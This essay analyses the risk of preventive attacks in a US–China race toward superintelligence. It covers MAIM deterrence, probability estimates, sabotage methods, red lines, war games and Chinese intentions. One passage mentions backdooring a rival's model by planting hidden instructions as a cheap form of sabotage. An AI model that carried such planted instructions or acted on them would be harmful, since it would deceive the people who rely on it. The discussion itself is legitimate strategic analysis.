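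Chinese AI companies also face regulatory delays. Since 2022, platforms that could influence public opinion have had to register details of their algorithms and report changes, and major updates can lead to a security review. By November 2025, 611 generative AI services had completed the registration required before public launch. These rules slow the commercial products whose revenue pays for research, though they need not slow a secret military project.

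### Secure at home or dominant abroad

An authoritarian advantage could last because nobody can overthrow the regime or because no foreign rival can catch up with it. Research on surveillance offers some evidence for security at home but almost none for dominance abroad. A regime can have the first without the second. One family has ruled North Korea since 1948, but the country is poor and does not dominate any other.

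Security at home could still help a state abroad. If Talmadge is right that fear of coups holds such armies back, a ruler who no longer feared one could let the army train properly. A regime that lasted for centuries would also have more opportunities to take the lead. To use invented figures, a 2% chance of gaining a decisive advantage in each decade would amount to a 6% chance over 30 years and 33% over 200. A democracy that lasted as long would have more opportunities too.

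Security at home could also make a government worse at competing with other states. Rulers learn from protests that a policy is failing, and the White Paper protests of 2022 probably helped to end China's Covid lockdowns. A regime that could prevent every protest might keep a ruinous policy for much longer and fall behind its rivals.

The surveillance studies are a poor guide to how large any of these effects would be with powerful AI. Their data end by 2021, before language models were in wide use. In *AI-tocracy*, an increase of one standard deviation in police AI weakened the effect of the weather on unrest by a quarter. That trend comes from cities with slightly different camera systems, so it cannot be extended to predict that four standard deviations would eliminate the effect. The cities also all relied on human police. If machines replaced them, control could increase suddenly, in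 a way that correlations from the 2010s could not predict.

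## Whether a state that is behind would strike first: deterrence theory and war games

A ruler with nothing to fear at home still has foreign rivals. If the ruler's country leads in AI, those rivals might hack or bomb its data centres while they still can, rather than let the lead grow. Most writers on this danger imagine the United States in the lead and China deciding whether to attack, but much of the reasoning also applies if China leads.

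The most widely debated proposal is *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025). Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang founded the data company Scale AI. They think a state that tried to dominate the world through AI would provoke its rivals into sabotaging the attempt. If every state knows this, none has much to gain from trying. They call the stand-off Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction.

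If the leader carried on, a rival would escalate its sabotage, perhaps from secret tampering to open cyberattacks and missile strikes on data centres, and finally to attacks on targets unrelated to AI. Each step would give the leader a chance to stop. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, add that governments should discuss in advance what would provoke them, allow inspections, and avoid shielding their data centres so heavily that rivals panic.

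Unlike nuclear retaliation, this sabotage would come before the leading state had attacked anyone. Hendrycks and Khoja compare it to American action against Iran's nuclear programme. The comparison is imperfect because the United States and China could both retaliate with nuclear weapons, which Iran did not have.

### Three premises and their odds

Oscar Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, breaks the argument into three claims and estimates the chance of each, assuming that the earlier ones hold:

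1. China expects to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence (70%).
2. China responds with attacks that delay American AI by at least six months (60%).
3. The United States backs down rather than risk a world war (60%).

Multiplying these gives Delaney's overall figure of about 25%. The same estimates also give the chances of the other outcomes:

| Outcome | Chance |
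|---|---|
| China does not expect to lose its power | 30% |
| China expects it but does not cause a six-month delay | 28% |
| China causes the delay, and the United States does not back down | 17% |
| China causes the delay, and the United States backs down | 25% |

The third outcome, in which China attacks and the United States carries on, is the most dangerous. By these estimates, it would happen twice for every three times the threat works. The estimates are one researcher's judgement, but anyone who favours the proposal because it might work should also consider how likely this outcome is.

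Delaney's main doubt about the first claim is that Chinese leaders might not believe in a decisive advantage until it was too late. Chinese spies could probably follow what American laboratories were doing, but predicting how a new technology will change the balance of power is much harder. Delaney also thinks influential people in China are more sceptical than their American counterparts that today's language models will lead to superintelligence.

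China might also expect to keep up. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney point out that China could steal a model's weights, or that AI might advance too steadily for anyone to get far ahead. A commenter defending the original paper below their essay accepts that only a large gap would justify an attack, and adds that theft is itself a kind of sabotage because it narrows the gap. That is sensible, but it makes the theory harder to test, because China could then carry out the threat by stealing a model, without stopping anyone's research.

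### What sabotage could achieve

A government under nuclear attack would usually know what was happening and who was responsible, and its retaliation would almost certainly be devastating. Wildeford and Delaney doubt that sabotaging AI would be nearly as reliable. A company could rebuild a damaged data centre, move its training elsewhere, spread it over several sites or put it underground. The attacker would also risk a war, and American nuclear policy in 2018 allowed for a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack.

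*Refining MAIM* (2025), by David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, examines the methods of sabotage more closely. Developers watch a model's performance throughout training, so they can go back to an earlier copy if somebody corrupts it. Malicious software could instead try to destroy the chips. The best-known precedent is Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged Iranian uranium-enrichment machines, but it probably affected only 11% of the machines it could have hit. AI chips vary in type and are kept in many places, and their operators could stop an attack from spreading by turning off the power.

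Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the largest data centres are too big and too hot to hide underground easily, that most laboratories have weak security, and that a powerful state could block the supply of advanced chips for months or years. A leading state that tried to protect everything would have less money and time for research. They also argue that the threat of sabotage works even if nobody can identify the saboteur, because the target still loses the training run. Delaney adds a cheaper method. China could plant hidden instructions in an American model, or just say that it had, and American commanders might then be afraid to trust the model with weapons.

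A delay could affect whether a lead lasts almost as much as a complete halt would. Amodei puts the usual American lead over China at no more than 6 to 12 months. A six-month delay to American work would remove at least half of that lead if China's work continued at full speed. But the United States could sabotage Chinese projects in return, and then the gap might hardly change.

Abecassis argues that delay alone would not deter a government that hoped to rule the world. A rival would have to threaten that government's cities, power stations or armed forces, which would be far more dangerous. So sabotage could keep a lead small without stopping anyone from racing.

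### Where to draw the line

A threat works best if the other side knows what would trigger it. Hendrycks suggests fully automated AI research as the trigger, meaning thousands of AIs designing their successors without human help. Abecassis thinks this may be too late, because a foreign government might have very little time to notice and respond. Automation also increases gradually, so if AI does 60% of the research one year and 70% the next, it is hard to say when the laboratory crossed the line. A model that gets better at ordinary programming will probably get better at AI research too, so a rival could not easily object to one without objecting to the other.

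Inspections would help, and Hendrycks and colleagues think that threats of sabotage could persuade the leading state to accept them. Abecassis finds this circular, because the rival needs inspections to know when to carry out its threat.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most forecasts put the time from automated research to superintelligence at months or years. They also argue that a red line doesn't have to be exact. The United States has never specified how much damage from a cyberattack would provoke a nuclear response, yet nobody has taken down its power grid with a cyberattack. If warnings failed, a small act of sabotage would show the leading state that it had gone too far.

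The power grid example suits threats against sudden, obvious attacks better than threats against slow progress. A hacker who blacks out a country knows the act is drastic, but a company that automates a little more of its research each month may not realise it has crossed a line until a rival attacks. Abecassis prefers to draw the line much earlier, at the manufacture of advanced chips or their concentration in large data centres. Outsiders could monitor that more easily, but both countries would have to give up some of AI's benefits, and both have already built such data centres.

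### Whether the leader would back down

Iskander Rehman and two colleagues at RAND raised a further problem, which Hendrycks and Khoja quote. A state loses its AI programme whether it stops to avoid sabotage or carries on and is sabotaged. If the programme had, say, a 30% chance of surviving, a government that wants superintelligence would do better to carry on, unless the attack also did other damage.

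Hendrycks and Khoja reply that if the leader carried on, it would have to spend heavily on protection, and that by ignoring repeated warnings it would convince its rivals that it wanted to dominate them, which could bring worse attacks. This is a reasonable answer, but it relies on the same threat of escalation that makes the plan dangerous.

Delaney thinks American voters care much more about avoiding nuclear war than about dominating the world. China might also offer to slow its own AI in return, and an American president could present the deal as a safety measure. But hawks might call the deal surrender, or Washington might think Beijing was bluffing, because China has issued many "final warnings" without acting on them.

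If China led, its leaders would not have to worry about an election, so Delaney's point about voters would not apply. They could also hide a concession more easily by controlling the news. But they would face American nuclear weapons, just as Washington would face Chinese ones if the United States led. It is unclear which government would find it easier to stop.

Delaney notes that supporters of the proposal might also want governments to put data centres in remote places, where an attack would kill fewer people, and to stop short of the strongest cybersecurity so that rivals could see what was happening inside. Limiting cybersecurity conflicts with one of Anthropic's reasons for delaying its next model, which was to make the weights harder to steal. Weak security might reassure Beijing, but it would also let in criminals and other governments.

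### Why an open attack is usually unattractive

A missile strike on a data centre, unlike sabotage, could not be kept secret. *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a RAND working paper by Burdette and Demelash, sets out the conditions that make preventive war more or less likely. Rendall and colleagues cite it in saying they find it hard to imagine China or the United States going to war with a nuclear-armed rival over activity that looks harmless. Data centres also run search engines and store hospital records, so a leader who bombed one would have to persuade the public, and probably allies, that the victim's research was about to threaten their survival.

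Rendall and colleagues give two other reasons for doubt. Leaders have no experience of superintelligence and may dismiss it as science fiction, and an attack might not end the rival's programme. The American government rejected preventive war around 1950, even though the weapon it feared had already destroyed two cities.

Hendrycks and Khoja expect attitudes to change as governments learn more, and point out that mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930. Rendall and colleagues concede that a government might risk nuclear war if it could see that a rival's AI was rapidly improving itself, just as the United States risked it over Soviet missiles in Cuba in 1962. A war over Taiwan could also remove the main obstacle to a strike, since attacking a data centre would not start a war if the two countries were already fighting.

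### Acting on a false belief

Karl Mueller of RAND argues in the Perry World House volume that leaders decide whether to attack based on what they believe AI will do. If a Chinese or American leader thinks a rival is about to become invincible, that belief could cause a war just as easily if it is wrong.

A simple calculation shows how much depends on belief. Suppose a government values its present position at 100, life under a dominant rival at 20, and a nuclear war at 0. It thinks a rival's AI project will either lead to domination or do no harm. If it attacks, there is some risk of nuclear war. If there is no war, the attack either ends the project or has no effect. The table shows the highest risk of nuclear war the government should accept:

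| Believed chance that the project leads to domination | If the attack always ends the project | If it works half the time |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 8% | 4% |
| 50% | 40% | 25% |
| 90% | 72% | 56% |

The values are invented, and most governments would probably rank nuclear war much further below foreign domination than these values do. The AI is the same in every row, so the change in the leader's opinion alone raises the acceptable risk of war ninefold when the attack is sure to work.

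The newsletter Import AI draws a similar conclusion from the later version of the RAND paper, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, which is that the race makes war more likely "if people believe in powerful AI". This puts government advisers in a dilemma, because leaders who don't understand AI may ignore a real danger, while leaders convinced of its power may be more willing to attack. MAIM works only if leaders are convinced, since nobody will threaten war over a technology they think is harmless.

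Mueller describes three ways to discourage an attack:

- A state can protect its AI projects so that an attack looks likely to fail. This can be expensive, and an attacker may simply choose whatever remains unprotected.
- It can threaten retaliation. An equal response may not be enough, because a state that is losing the race might gladly sacrifice its own AI projects to destroy the leader's. The threat is also weak if the attacker expects to remain anonymous.
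- It can make peace more attractive, for example by sharing technology or being open about its plans. Mueller recalls that Japan started a disastrous war in 1941 because its leaders thought their position was desperate.

A state cannot use all of these fully at once, since it can't make its data centres very safe and also leave them exposed to reassure a rival. Mueller therefore favours measures that protect a country without threatening anyone, such as spare capacity and better ways to trace a cyberattack. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) develops this into a plan for the United States to concentrate on surviving the transition to powerful AI, whether or not it wins the race. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* also recommends restraint and resilience over threats of preventive war.

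Measures such as building spare power stations would also do less harm than bombing a data centre if a rival's AI proved less powerful than feared, because the country would have wasted some money rather than started a needless war.

### Speed or ambiguity

Sarah Kreps, a political scientist, argues in the same volume that if false beliefs are dangerous, it might be safer to get through the uncertain period quickly. She thinks the most dangerous time is before powerful AI arrives, when governments have to guess what their rivals can do. She compares it to the period from 1945 to 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union went through crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. Once powerful AI existed, it could help governments predict how a rival would react to a blockade or a new weapon, so they might make fewer mistakes.

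Miles Brundage thinks speed itself is the danger. Companies that rush test their models less and protect them badly. Armies might hand so many decisions to machines that two automated systems could start a war before anyone understood what was happening, much as trading programs caused a sudden stock market crash in 2010. The Cold War rivals had years to work out hotlines and treaties, whereas AI could change the balance of power within weeks or months.

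A shorter race is safer only if the yearly risk of war does not rise too much. If a slow race lasts ten years with a 1% chance of war each year, the total risk is about 10%. The total risk of a two-year race is about 8% if the yearly chance is 4%, and about 12% if it is 6%.

Kreps also assumes that governments can see roughly how well their rivals' models perform and how much compute they use. She admits that an authoritarian state might prefer secrecy, and that an open state could then be at a disadvantage. Since competition gives everyone a reason to hide their best work, her fast but visible race may be hard to achieve. Her paper put full AGI 15 to 30 years away, while Brundage expected AI to do almost all valuable computer work better and more cheaply than people by the end of 2027. Progress since then has been closer to his timetable, so governments may face a fast race even without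 the openness she thinks it needs.

### What players do in war games

In a tabletop exercise, people play governments or companies, and an organiser describes events and decides what happens after each move. Abecassis has seen two such exercises on AI races, Superintelligence Rising and AI 2027. The American and Chinese sides often secretly sabotaged each other's AI projects. Both projects slowed, but neither stopped. Abecassis had not yet seen a game in which spying, cyberattacks or even missile strikes halted AI development, though he calls this a limited sample.

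The players' choices fit the idea that a government would turn to secret sabotage before open war. But the games are evidence against sabotage as a deterrent, because both sides suffered it and kept racing.

The projects' survival is weaker evidence, because in a game the organiser or the rules determine how much damage an attack does. If the organiser thinks companies can recover quickly, the projects will survive however cleverly the players attack them. Studying how long a company takes to replace its chips and power supply would be a better way to find out whether the projects would survive a real attack.

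Players don't face the real consequences of ordering a missile strike, which may make them bolder than real leaders. People who agree to spend a day playing an AI race may also already think superintelligence is possible, whereas Rendall and colleagues expect many real leaders to dismiss it. By the reasoning in the table above, people who think it is possible would be expected to attack sooner.

If eight out of ten groups in a war game chose sabotage, this would not mean that a real government had an 80% chance of doing so. The players' explanations are more useful than the count. If several groups attacked because they could not tell whether a rival had automated its research, governments would have a good reason to work on inspections before a crisis.

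### Whether China is racing to superintelligence

All of this assumes that both countries want superintelligence and fear what the other would do with it. The evidence about China is mixed. In 2025 its government published a global action plan that called for international cooperation on developing and regulating AI. The American think tank NIPP (2026) doubts that such cooperation would restrain China, which it says has often accepted the benefits of trade agreements while avoiding their obligations. If true, this suggests that China might break an agreement on AI, but it doesn't show that China wants to dominate the world.

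Both the American and the Chinese action plans also call for developing open models, according to *Open Models, Soft Power, and the Spectrum of U.S.-China Artificial Intelligence Competition* (Daniels and Dohmen, 2026). A government that wanted a monopoly would have little reason to give its best models away, but publishing them makes sense for a country that is behind and wants foreign users, and that country could stop once it was ahead.

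Rendall and colleagues quote Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies the politics of AI, as concluding that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence and lasting dominance is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Much of the lobbying comes from technology companies, which may benefit from it. Rendall and colleagues also do not see the secrecy and controls on technology that marked the nuclear arms race. They doubt that the United States is racing consistently, since it has repeatedly loosened its limits on chip sales to China. However, a commission set up by the US Congress recommended in 2024 that the country start a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire powerful AI.

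Public statements are limited evidence of what a secretive government intends. The Soviet Union, for example, did not announce its bomb programme. By October 2025, NBC News had reported that people in China had started to talk about superintelligence. China's small stock of chips does not show whether Beijing wants to race, because American export controls would keep the stock small either way. Better evidence would be China devoting a large share of those chips to one secret project, or suddenly banning the publication of AI research.

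Mueller suggests another possibility, that China is content to let the Americans build powerful AI first, then copy it and put it to better use. A government with that plan would have good reason not to attack American laboratories, because an attack would destroy the research it hoped to steal. But it might change its plans once it had caught up, so China's present aims are better evidence about whether it will attack American projects in the next few years than about what it would do with a lead of its own.
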